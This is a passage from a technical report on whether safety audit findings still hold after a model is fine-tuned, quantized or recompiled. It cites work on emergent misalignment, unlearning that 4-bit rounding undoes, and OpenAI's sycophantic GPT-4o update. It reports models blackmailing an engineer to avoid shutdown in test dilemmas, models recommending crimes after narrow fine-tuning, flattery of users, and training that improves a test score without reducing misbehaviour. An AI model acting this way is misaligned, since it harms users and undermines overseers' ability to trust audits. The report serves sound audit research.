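*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes a way to prove that a change stays within such limits without revealing the weights. The developer of the audited model publishes a commitment to its weights. Somebody else fine-tunes the model, publishes a commitment to the new weights and attaches a proof that the difference is within limits chosen by the auditor, who can set a different limit for each block of weights. The table shows the limits Shang and colleagues used for GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million weights, after fine-tuning it with LoRA adapters of rank 8.

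| Limit on | Kind of fine-tuning it suits | Limit in the GPT-2 test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Training that discourages large changes | 3.0 for each of 24 feed-forward matrices |
| Rank of the change | LoRA adapters | 8 for each of 48 attention matrices |
| Number of changed weights | Training only a few inputs, such as a prompt prefix | 200 in the table of token embeddings |

The size of a change to the weights is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight. A feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 has about 2.4 million weights, so a limit of 3.0 allows every weight to change by about 0.002, or a single weight to change by 3.0.

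The rank of a change is the number of column-times-row products needed to build it, which for a LoRA adapter is at most the adapter's rank. Suppose a patch changes a block of four weights by 1 and 2 in the top row and by 3 and 6 in the bottom row. The fine-tuner writes these changes as one polynomial, 1 + 2y + 3x + 6xy. Because the change has rank 1, the polynomial factors into (1 + 3x)(1 + 2y). The fine-tuner commits to both forms before the verifier picks x and y at random, say x = 2 and y = 5. Both forms give 77, so the check passes. If the last change were 7 instead of 6, the first form would give 87 and the check would fail. The real protocol draws x and y from such a large range that a change whose rank is too high has almost no chance of passing. The fine-tuner also hides the values, so the verifier learns only that the limits hold, not which weights changed.

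The GPT-2 proof took 6.2 minutes to make on one processor core and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It was 1.7 MB, while the full list of changes would be 216 MB and would reveal the patch. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so a finished system will have different timings.

When Shang and colleagues tested false claims, the rank check rejected all 500 updates of rank 16 that were declared as rank 8, and the size check rejected 498 of 500 updates that were 1.5 times the declared size limit. The published formula for the size check implies a much lower rejection rate. The check gives each change a random plus or minus sign, adds them up, and repeats this 40 times. For an honest update at the limit, each total is typically about as large as the limit. Since honest updates should almost never fail, the formula sets the cut-off at 4.4 times the limit. An update 1.5 times the limit would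 then have a total above the cut-off in only about 13% of proofs. The rejection rate reaches 99.5% only for updates nearly three times the limit. The prototype may have used a tighter cut-off, but an auditor who follows the formula should assume that the real limit is about three times the declared one.

The method only suits changes that have some structure. Shang and colleagues prove that if a patch may change a fixed share of the weights in any way, a proof with a purely statistical guarantee has to grow in proportion to the number of weights. Rounding changes nearly every weight in no simple pattern, so a faithful 4-bit build of the audited model would exceed the method's limits on rank and on the number of changed weights.

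A valid proof does not show which data the fine-tuner used or how the patched model behaves, and Shang and colleagues recommend behavioural tests alongside it. In theory, a limit on the size of the weight change also limits how much the outputs can change, if the auditor knows the maximum amount by which the model can amplify a weight change. But if the outputs can change by up to 1,000 for each unit of change in the weights, a limit of 3.0 allows a token's score to move by up to 3,000, when the scores of the top two tokens often differ by less than 1.

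### Small patches with wide effects

Shang and colleagues argue that harmful patches usually need changes that are large or coordinated across many layers, so tight limits on patches make attacks harder. Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, gives reasons to doubt this.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and it then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. The misalignment rate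 was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared. The two sets of training data were almost identical, so there is little reason to expect that a limit on the size or rank of a patch would exclude one of the resulting patches but not the other.

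Even a very simple patch can produce the effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B with a single rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 adapter holds 8,192 numbers. Their adapter is well within the rank limit of 8 that Shang and colleagues used, but it had a large scaling factor, so a limit on the size of the weight change might still have excluded it. However, the abstract of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that broad misalignment is a more stable and more efficient solution than misalignment confined to the training subject. If "efficient" means that it takes a smaller change to the weights, a tight limit on size could favour broad misalignment.

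Nadaf's experiments suggest how a small patch can have such wide effects. Nadaf gave an unmodified copy of Qwen2.5-14B the same answers to read twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was cautious. The resulting differences in the model's internal activations lay along largely the same few directions for four unrelated subjects. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the unmodified model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. On this account, the training only has to push the model along directions it already has. The evidence comes from one model, though, and removing the directions also stopped the model learning the narrow behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as unsettled, because researchers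 have tested competing explanations on different models and data.

Most small patches probably do not cause emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was concentrated in the DeepSeek and Qwen families above 200 billion weights. Nadaf's fine-tunes of the 14-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time when trained on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time when trained on the security-course version. This is the reverse of the original result. The 27.7% figure came from a separate experiment with different questions.

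The effect also depends on details of the data that seem unimportant. Rao and colleagues first found that about 40 examples of good advice were enough to realign a misaligned model, and that it then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the lengths were similar, the second round made the model misaligned again. Training length matters too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, and stopping early prevented misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Two checkpoints from the same training run could therefore meet the same limit on weight change and behave very differently.

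An auditor who repeats only the refusal tests could miss emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of it on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests. The misaligned models mostly gave harmful answers to harmless questions, and their answers to harmful ones changed little. The choice of harmless questions also matters, because misalignment shows up more on some than on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. That might eventually help auditors choose which questions to ask.

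### Training that improves one test

A patch can also change a model's behaviour less than its maker hopes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's own models, which sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved on three tests of this kind.

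| Training data | Approximate tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also discuss the model's values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

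Training on dilemmas similar to the tests greatly improved test results but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did as well on the tests with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and had the best overall misbehaviour score on an older version of Anthropic's alignment assessment. The same pattern appears in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some training on these artificial dilemmas. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

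The number of training tokens doesn't measure how far the weights moved, so these results do not directly test a limit on weight changes. They do show that the amount of training is a poor guide to how widely a patch changes behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on something close to the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. If a developer patches a model this way after it fails an audit test, a pass on the same test is weak evidence that the fault has gone.

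### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, but users saw the name GPT-4o throughout.

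The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it individually. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

OpenAI had run four kinds of checks before release:

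- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, focused mostly on harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company went ahead with the release because the scores were good, despite the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

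OpenAI's account does not include how far the weights moved, so nobody can tell from it whether a limit on weight changes would have caught the update. A definition of sameness based on OpenAI's test scores would have counted the updated model as the same. Approving each change separately would not have helped either, because the problem came from the combination. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later included "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch" in its list of lessons.

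### Patches that disappear when someone rounds the weights

Rounding to 4 bits can cancel a patch at a single weight, as in the earlier adapter example, but it can also enlarge one. For example, a patch might lower two weights, 0.42 and 0.46, by 0.02 each, with the same rounding steps as before, 0.10 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits.

| Original weight | Patched weight | Original at 4 bits | Patched at 4 bits | Change left at 4 bits | Change left at 8 bits |
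|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.019 |
| 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.025 |

Suppose a patch changes two weights by 0.02 each. Quantizing to 8 bits roughly preserves both changes. Quantizing to 4 bits, with a rounding step of 0.10, erases the first change and enlarges the second to 0.10, because only the second pushes its weight across a rounding boundary. An edit of 0.02 has about a one in five chance of doing this, so in a large model about 80% of such edits would be erased and the rest would become five times as large.

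Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that 4-bit rounding can undo a patch almost completely. They studied unlearning, in which a developer edits a finished model to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private or copyrighted text. Retraining the model without the data would be more reliable but is usually too expensive.

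One test used the Harry Potter novels. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the model's continuations of passages from the books matched the real text. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the text less likely, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the text as an example of a bad answer. With each method, the developer also needs to protect the knowledge the model should keep, either by training the model on other material at the same time or by penalizing changes in its predictions on that material.

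| Version of the model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not listed | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with other training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with other training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, with penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference, but at 4 bits three of the four edited models could again reproduce much of the novels. The model trained without the novels gained nothing from rounding, so the edited models must still have held the text in some form. At full precision, models edited with methods that protect other knowledge kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and at 4 bits they kept 83%. GPTQ and AWQ gave nearly the same results as plain rounding.

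Zhang and colleagues blame the small size of the edits. Developers use low learning rates for unlearning, at most about 0.00001 in the common benchmarks, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama-3-8B. Low rates protect the model's other knowledge, but they leave most weights rounding to the same values as before unlearning. Patches made with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses higher learning rates, may survive rounding better.

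The loss of edits in rounding may be only part of the explanation. In the two-weight example, the average change is still large after rounding, because rounding enlarges the edits that survive. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, that unlearning works only for weights very close to the developer's final values, so almost any disturbance the size of 4-bit rounding brings the knowledge back. In their tests on news articles, the knowledge retained rose from about 13% to 54% at 4 bits.

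### Attempts to make edits survive

One repair is to make larger edits in fewer places. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and changed only the parts of the model most closely connected to the unwanted text. For gradient ascent with a penalty, this cut the 4-bit score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4. But the score for related knowledge the model should have kept fell from 51.3 to 35.5, and one of the other repaired models lost nearly all its accuracy on a truthfulness test. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also concentrates larger edits in selected layers and reports that more of the edited weights crossed a 4-bit rounding boundary as a result.

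During unlearning, Wang and colleagues simulate the rounding on the weights most sensitive to it and leave most layers unchanged. The table gives their results on news articles for gradient ascent combined with other training. Scores are for questions about the articles.

| Version | Articles to forget | Articles to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 28.9 | 34.2 |
| 4-bit, no repair | 50.1 | 47.7 |
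| 4-bit, repaired by Zhang and colleagues' method | 34.6 | 32.0 |
| 4-bit, repaired by Wang and colleagues' method | 28.3 | 32.8 |

The repaired 4-bit model behaves much like the full-precision patched one. It has also lost a lot of the knowledge it should have kept, but the unlearning caused most of that loss before quantization.

Rounding doesn't affect every unlearning method in the same way. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested six existing methods at 4 bits on the same benchmark. Scores for one, SimNPO, rose by up to 71 points, which means the forgotten text came back. Scores for another, RMU, fell on all four measures, so rounding made its forgetting stronger. An auditor who knows only that a patch is an unlearning patch therefore can't predict how rounding will affect it.

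*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) avoids the problem by leaving the weights alone. Its method, GUARD-IT, adjusts the model's activations while it runs, using values computed separately for each quantized version. Its average results at 4 and 8 bits were within 0.01 of each other in five of six settings. Because the weights don't change, the patched model has the same hash as the unpatched one, which still retains the unwanted text. Anyone who copies the weights without the added software gets the unpatched model.

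### What a weight limit tells an auditor

A proof of the kind Shang and colleagues describe links a patched model to the audited weights, which is useful when the vendor keeps the weights secret. It can rule out a swap for an unrelated model, whose weights would differ from the audited ones by far more than any reasonable limit. It can also show that particular parts of the model are unchanged, if the auditor allows no changed weights there. A finding about those weights alone, such as a fault in one layer, then still holds.

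Like behavioural margins, weight limits add up over successive patches. Ten patches of rank 8 can produce a total change of rank 80, and ten changes of size 3.0 can produce one of size 30, so each proof should compare the new version with the audited weights.

A limit proved for 16-bit weights also does not carry over to 4-bit builds. In the two-weight example, the patch measures 0.028 at 16 bits, but the 4-bit builds of the original and patched versions differ by 0.10. Connecting a 4-bit build of a patched model to an audit requires a proof for the 16-bit patch, then a bit-for-bit rebuild of the 4-bit file from the patched weights. Even then, the auditor has to test the 4-bit build itself, both for the fault the patch was meant to fix and for behaviour on unrelated subjects.

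## Which audit results carry over to a changed model

An audit usually produces several kinds of finding, and one change to a model can undo some of them and leave others standing. Suppose an auditor reports four things about a 16-bit model and the software around it:

- The model refused 92% of 1,000 harmful requests. This is a measured rate.
- It solved none of 40 difficult hacking tasks, even with good tools and some extra training. This is a capability ceiling, a limit on what the model can do.
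- It never tried to switch off its own monitoring in 3,000 trials. This is the absence of a rare behaviour.
- The small image classifier that screens users' uploads will keep its label for a certain picture as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1/255. This is a formal proof, which covers every such change instead of a sample of them.

The measured rate carries over if the changed model responds to the same prompts in much the same way on average. The ceiling carries over if the change adds no ability and users have no better tools than the auditor had. A finding that a rare behaviour is absent is much harder to carry over, because a change too small to move any average can still make a rare response a thousand times more common. The proof carries over only if the weights and arithmetic stay the same, or if a second proof bounds the effect of the change.

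### From one token to a whole response

One general guarantee covers every audit finding about responses. It uses the total variation distance between two models' response distributions for the same prompt. The table shows an invented example with only three possible responses.

| Response | Audited model | Variant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Helps a little | 0.07 | 0.08 | +0.01 |
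| Complies fully | 0.03 | 0.05 | +0.02 |

The variant gives the last two responses more often, by 0.01 and 0.02, which add up to a total variation distance of 0.03. No event's probability can differ between the models by more than this. An event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its responses, so the gap is largest for the event that contains exactly the responses the variant gives more often. Here that event is "helps at all", which has a probability of 0.10 under the audited model and 0.13 under the variant.

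The same argument works for any number of responses. If two response distributions differ by at most d in total variation, the probability of any event differs by at most d between them. An event can be anything that depends only on the response, such as whether it contains a working exploit, so the bound also covers events that nobody has thought to test.

Nobody can list every response a language model might give, but an auditor with both sets of weights can compare next-token probabilities. Rababah and colleagues define a response's probability as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. Suppose that at every step, given the same text so far, the two models' next-token distributions overlap by at least 0.99. If the models' random sampling is coordinated to make their choices match as often as possible, they pick the same token at each such step with a probability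 of at least 0.99. They therefore produce the same first 200 tokens with a probability of at least 0.99^200, or about 0.13. The probability of any outcome determined by those 200 tokens can then differ between the models by at most 1 − 0.99^200, or about 0.87.

| Smallest overlap at any step | Largest d, 1 token | Largest d, 200 tokens | Largest d, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.99996 |
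| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.999995 | 0.000005 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

To keep d to 0.001 over 200 tokens, the gap at each step has to be about 0.000005, 2,000 times smaller than 0.01. Some models would reach the worst case. If the audited model never swears and a variant has a 1% chance of swearing at each step, the overlap is 0.99 at every step, but 87% of the variant's 200-token responses contain a swear word.

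The expected acceptance rate (EAR) cannot replace the 0.99, because it is an average and the formula needs a minimum that holds at every step. An average supports a weaker guarantee if the auditor measures it on the audited model's own responses to the audit's prompts. The rate of any event, averaged over those prompts, then changes by at most the average gap multiplied by the number of tokens. With 200-token responses and an average gap of 0.001, the limit is 20 percentage points.

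A real variant can stay much closer to the original than the worst case allows. Helcig and colleagues measured an EAR of 0.954 for one 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B. At that EAR, the formula allows almost any change over 200 tokens, yet the version kept nearly all of the original's scores. Under greedy decoding, each model has only one response to each prompt, so d is 1 if even one word differs. In Kaya's test, where the auditor had written the start of each reply, only 8% of the 8-bit Qwen2.5-3B build's replies and 35% of the Llama-3.2-3B build's matched their originals' token for token. The rates of harmful replies still moved by only about a point. Most changed tokens alter the wording of a reply without changing whether it is a refusal.

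The bound is therefore most useful for very short outputs. If a model uses one token to answer a multiple-choice question or label a message as spam, an overlap of 0.99 on every input limits the change in any rate to 1 percentage point. For longer responses, an auditor will learn more by measuring the rate again.

A different kind of bound covers a model's average loss, a penalty that is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. In *PRISM*, Lin and Sun (2026) calculate this bound from the vectors that a model computes just before its output layer. They run the original and the variant on the same text and measure how much the vectors' typical length, the vectors' arrangement and the output layer have changed. They then multiply the differences in the vectors by the most that the output layer could amplify them.

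The method covers both quantized models and LoRA patches. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, its bound on the change in loss held for every quantized version but was usually far too high, because it assumes every token is as sensitive as the worst one. The method was much better at ranking variants. Its rank correlation with the real change in loss averaged 0.875 for quantized versions and 0.831 for patched ones (1 is a perfect ranking), and eight sequences of text were enough to reproduce the order. An auditor with many variants could use it to choose which to test first. It can't support a finding about rare behaviour, because one changed response in 10,000 barely affects an average over all tokens.

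### Capability ceilings

Rounding usually removes ability, so a ceiling measured on a 16-bit model normally holds for its 8-bit and 4-bit builds. The main exception is an ability that the developer trained out of the model. In the Harry Potter test described earlier, 4-bit rounding brought back much of the text that unlearning had suppressed. Before applying a ceiling to a quantized build, an auditor needs to know whether the model never had the ability or a patch suppressed it.

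Patches can also add ability. If the auditor tried to raise the model's score with extra training, the highest score reached is good evidence about what patches of a similar kind and size can do, but not about larger patches or ones trained on better data. New tools can raise the model's highest achievable score without changing its weights.

A lower running cost can also affect whether an audit result carries over. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts and the auditor's budget pays for 25 attempts. The chance of at least one success is 22%. If a 4-bit copy succeeds just as often but costs half as much to run, the same budget pays for 50 attempts, and the chance rises to 39%. A ceiling should therefore include the number of attempts as well as the score.

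For a ceiling, only gains matter, so the auditor can run a single one-sided test for improvement. Singh's formula gives the right number of questions for this test, though it gives too few for an 80% chance of passing both equivalence tests. But ceilings often rest on a few difficult tasks. A model that solves none of 40 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 7%, at 95% confidence, and a re-test on the same 40 tasks could not reliably detect a rise from 1% to 5%.

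### A proof covers one arithmetic

Tools that prove properties of neural networks usually assume exact real arithmetic, but chips round after nearly every operation. In the earlier example of adding 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the exact sum was 101.2, but a single core computed 100. If a safety requirement sets a minimum sum of 101, a proof in exact arithmetic that the sum meets it is correct, but the single-core machine still violates the requirement.

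Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that this problem affects the leading verification tools. They prove that a tool can correctly bound a network's exact output and still fail to bound the output of the same network on a real machine. They tested well-known tools on networks they had designed to expose this gap, and every tool certified at least one network that could behave differently in use. They also show that the proof does hold for the machine if the machine always adds in the same order and the tool follows that order with the machine's precision and rounding. They conclude that a reliable tool will have to make strong assumptions about where the network runs. An auditor therefore needs to know which arithmetic a proof covers, because the proof may no longer apply once the network is recompiled.

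*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined how often this matters for ordinary networks, using small image classifiers. The certificates compare the winning label's lead over the next label with the most that lead can shrink between two pictures. If the lead is 2.0 and can shrink by at most 5 for each unit of distance, no picture closer than 0.4 to the original can get a different label, because 0.4 × 5 = 2.0.

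Murray found pairs of pictures that broke such certificates for all three normally trained classifiers, but the certified distances were tiny, at most about 0.000002 in FP32. In FP16 they ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.009, so using fewer bits widens the gap between a proof and what a real machine computes. At the distances people use, 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary test pictures found no failures. When Murray deliberately chose weights to cause failures, the search found false certificates for 0.25% to 7.9% of the certified test pictures, depending on the classifier, although each classifier lost less than two points of accuracy.

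Subtracting an allowance for rounding from the lead fixes the problem. In the example, if rounding can change the lead by 0.1 for either picture, the allowance is 0.2, and the certified distance falls from 0.4 to (2.0 − 0.2) ÷ 5 = 0.36. Murray's tool calculates this allowance for every picture within the certified distance, and takes milliseconds per picture.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's annual competition settles disputes when one tool claims a proof and another claims a counterexample. The organisers have to choose one arithmetic, so they run the counterexample in a fixed version of one program on an ordinary processor. They accept output differences of up to 0.0001, but don't penalise the tool that claimed a proof in these borderline cases. They note that a counterexample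 very close to the boundary could become valid or invalid with different software.

### Proving that a quantized network stays close

One option for an owner who wants to quantize a proved network is to prove the property again for the quantized version. According to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026), quantizing to a fixed precision does not make this easier. They study networks whose neurons pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once a tool has fixed which neurons are passing numbers on, the network in exact arithmetic is a linear function and easy to check, but a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 such patterns. The problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, and they prove that it remains NP-complete for quantized networks.

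Another form of this option is to prove the property for the software itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general program-checking tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single operations to whole networks. It uses code because the usual file formats leave out details such as number types and numerical optimisations.

The other option is to prove a limit on how far the quantized network's outputs can be from the original's. Suppose one proof shows that the original network scores the correct label at least 2.0 above every other label for all inputs in some region, and a second proof shows that rounding changes no score by more than 0.5 there. The correct label's score can fall by at most 0.5 and another label's can rise by at most 0.5, so the correct label still leads by at least 1.0 in the quantized network, and the original finding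 carries over.

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) presents a tool for proofs of this second kind. The tool tracks the difference between the original network and its quantized copy from layer to layer. In the paper's worked example, this limits the difference in a certain neuron's output to between −0.19 and +0.13. Subtracting the neuron's output range in the original (0.36 to 0.92) from its range in the copy (0.25 to 1.00) would give −0.67 to +0.64, which is much too wide because it compares the original's output for one input with the copy's output for another. If the tool's final range is still too wide to prove the limit, it turns the question into a system of equations and inequalities for an exact solver.

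Zhang, Song and Sun tested QEBVerif on networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons at 4 to 10 bits. The largest, which recognises handwritten digits, has about 4 million weights. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) describe a newer method in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* that gives tighter limits for small regions of inputs. They compared it with QEBVerif's fast stage on ten aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons.

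| Largest change to each input | Width of the proved range, new method | Width of the proved range, QEBVerif's fast stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 steps | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 steps | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 26 steps | 705.6 | 435.0 |

A step is 1/256 on the networks' input scale. With both methods, the proved range grows much faster than the region, so these proofs work best for very small regions around one input.

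Language models are well beyond this. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million weights, but only 18 questions about it. Its benchmark for transformers, the type of network that language models use, had two image classifiers that their makers deliberately kept small, at 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100,000 times as many. Besides the difference in size, "the model refuses harmful requests" is much harder to write as a formula than "the label doesn't change".

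### Proofs that a server ran the model

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a company prove that it calculated an answer with the weights in a published commitment, without revealing the weights. These proofs work with whole numbers, and expressing floating-point rounding in them takes a lot of computation, so many systems first convert the model to an integer version and prove its calculation. A customer with a valid proof then knows that the integer version produced the answer. If the auditor tested only the BF16 model, the audit covers a different variant, and the simplest remedy is for the auditor to test the integer version too.

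One advantage of integer arithmetic is that the sum of a list of integers does not depend on the order of addition, provided the total fits in the available bits. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) reports an experiment that gave two different kernels identical 8-bit inputs for every linear layer in ordinary 8-bit versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Only about five numbers in a million differed between the kernels' results, and never by more than one step of BF16. The differences arose after the additions, when the kernel multiplies the integer total by a scale and rounds it.

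Another approach keeps floating-point arithmetic and accepts small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for each type of operation, based partly on the rounding rules and partly on measured errors. If someone disputes a result, the procedure narrows the dispute to one operation and checks it. Such a proof establishes the "same computation" in the sense used earlier, within a stated rounding error.

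### One audited model and five variants

The table applies the four definitions to an audited 16-bit model and five variants of it. The column on legal modification uses the EU guidelines for general-purpose models, on the assumption that the developer made the change. The last column lists the findings an auditor can carry over without retesting.

| Version | Same bytes | Same computation | Same outputs | No substantial modification | Findings that carry over |
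|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model, same set-up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| Repackaged: same weights, split into different files | Not by file hash, but yes by tensor hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All, if the tokenizer, template and software are the same |
| Recompiled: same file on a new chip | Yes | Yes, within a tolerance | Usually | Yes | Rates and ceilings, but proofs only if they cover the new arithmetic |
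| 8-bit build | No, but others may be able to rebuild it | No | Usually, within a few points | Yes | Most ceilings, and rates within a few points |
| 4-bit build | No, but others may be able to rebuild it | No | Depends on the build | Yes | Ceilings on abilities that the model never had |
| Patched model | No | No | Unknown until someone tests it | Yes | Findings about weights that the patch provably left alone |

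None of the four definitions matches the last column. By file hash, the repackaged copy is a different model, although every finding carries over to it, and the recompiled one is the same model, although its proofs may not carry over. The EU rule counts every row as the same model, including the patch, because it is meant to settle who has the provider's duties. Behaviour comes closest, but "usually" and "depends on the build" give no definite answer until someone sets a margin and runs a test.

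The hash column also doesn't reflect changes that happen while the model is running. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, point out that two services with identical weights can compute different functions if they store the KV cache or other intermediate results at different precisions. This can matter for safety, since some 8-bit formats removed far more refusals than others in the KV cache experiments described earlier. Anyone relying on a row of the table should therefore record the precision of the cache and other intermediate results along with the hash.

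Models that share neither bytes nor computation can also make identical predictions, in which case every finding about predictions carries over from one to the other. Eamaz and Soltanalian tried every possible set of two-valued weights for a very small classifier with 125 possible inputs, and found that different weights, run at different precisions, could give the same prediction on all 125. An auditor can establish such a match only when there are few enough inputs to check them all, and a language model has far too many.

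The rebuilding in the 8-bit and 4-bit rows may not be possible for builds made on GPUs, as GPTQ and AWQ builds usually are. Liu and Tsai, who tested rebuilding with llama.cpp on CPUs, expect that some GPU methods will never give identical bytes, and that users will have to rely on a signed statement from whoever made the file. A model can also be built to behave well at full precision and differently once somebody quantizes it, so audit results are less safe to carry over when the auditor does not trust the producer.

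### Testing both versions on the same prompts

Repeating a full audit for every build would take a lot of work, much of it spent designing tests, searching for prompts that cause trouble and trying to draw out hidden abilities. A paired re-test skips most of that. The auditor runs the variant and the audited model on the same prompts and compares the results item by item, with a margin chosen in advance for each finding.

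For a benchmark score, Singh's formula requires 1,855 questions for a 2-point margin at the typical churn across all 1,707 published comparisons, or about 2,600 for an 80% chance of passing both equivalence tests. Singh recommends that anyone claiming equivalence declare the margin, run the paired test, report churn next to the score difference, compare the number of questions with the number required, and publish the item-by-item results so that others can apply a stricter margin later without rerunning the models.

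Kaya's study is a good example of how to re-test refusals. Besides using the 8-bit control, it set a margin of 5 points and fixed the date that Llama's chat template inserts, so that both versions received the same text. When the model had to continue a reply that had already begun, the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B passed, because the 90% interval for its change in harmful replies ran from −3.0 to +3.0 points by the AI judge's labels. Kaya collected human labels for only a sample of the replies, and by those labels the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7 points, which is too wide to show whether the change stayed within the margin. An auditor who doesn't trust an AI judge therefore needs many more human labels.

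The same build failed to stay within 5 points in the other setting, where it wrote the whole reply and complied much less often. A pass applies only to the kind of prompt tested, so the re-test needs prompts from each setting the audit's findings mention.

The choice of prompts can also bias the comparison. Suppose an auditor tests a variant on requests that the audited model failed to refuse. Any disturbance to the weights will change some answers, and because the audited model failed on all of these prompts, most changes will be improvements, so the variant will look safer than it is. Prompts that the audited model always handled well will make the variant look less safe than it is. The auditor should include prompts chosen before anyone saw the model's answers, and an 8-bit copy as a control. If the 8-bit copy also appears to improve by 6 points, the 4-bit build's improvement probably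 comes from the choice of prompts.

The audited model's findings can carry over, for the settings in the test, to a variant that passes. The auditor can publish that variant's hash so that everyone with the same file can rely on the result. A variant that fails needs its own audit, after which it becomes an audited model itself. Failing does not necessarily mean the variant is worse, as the drop in Llama's compliance shows.

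### Behaviour too rare for a re-test

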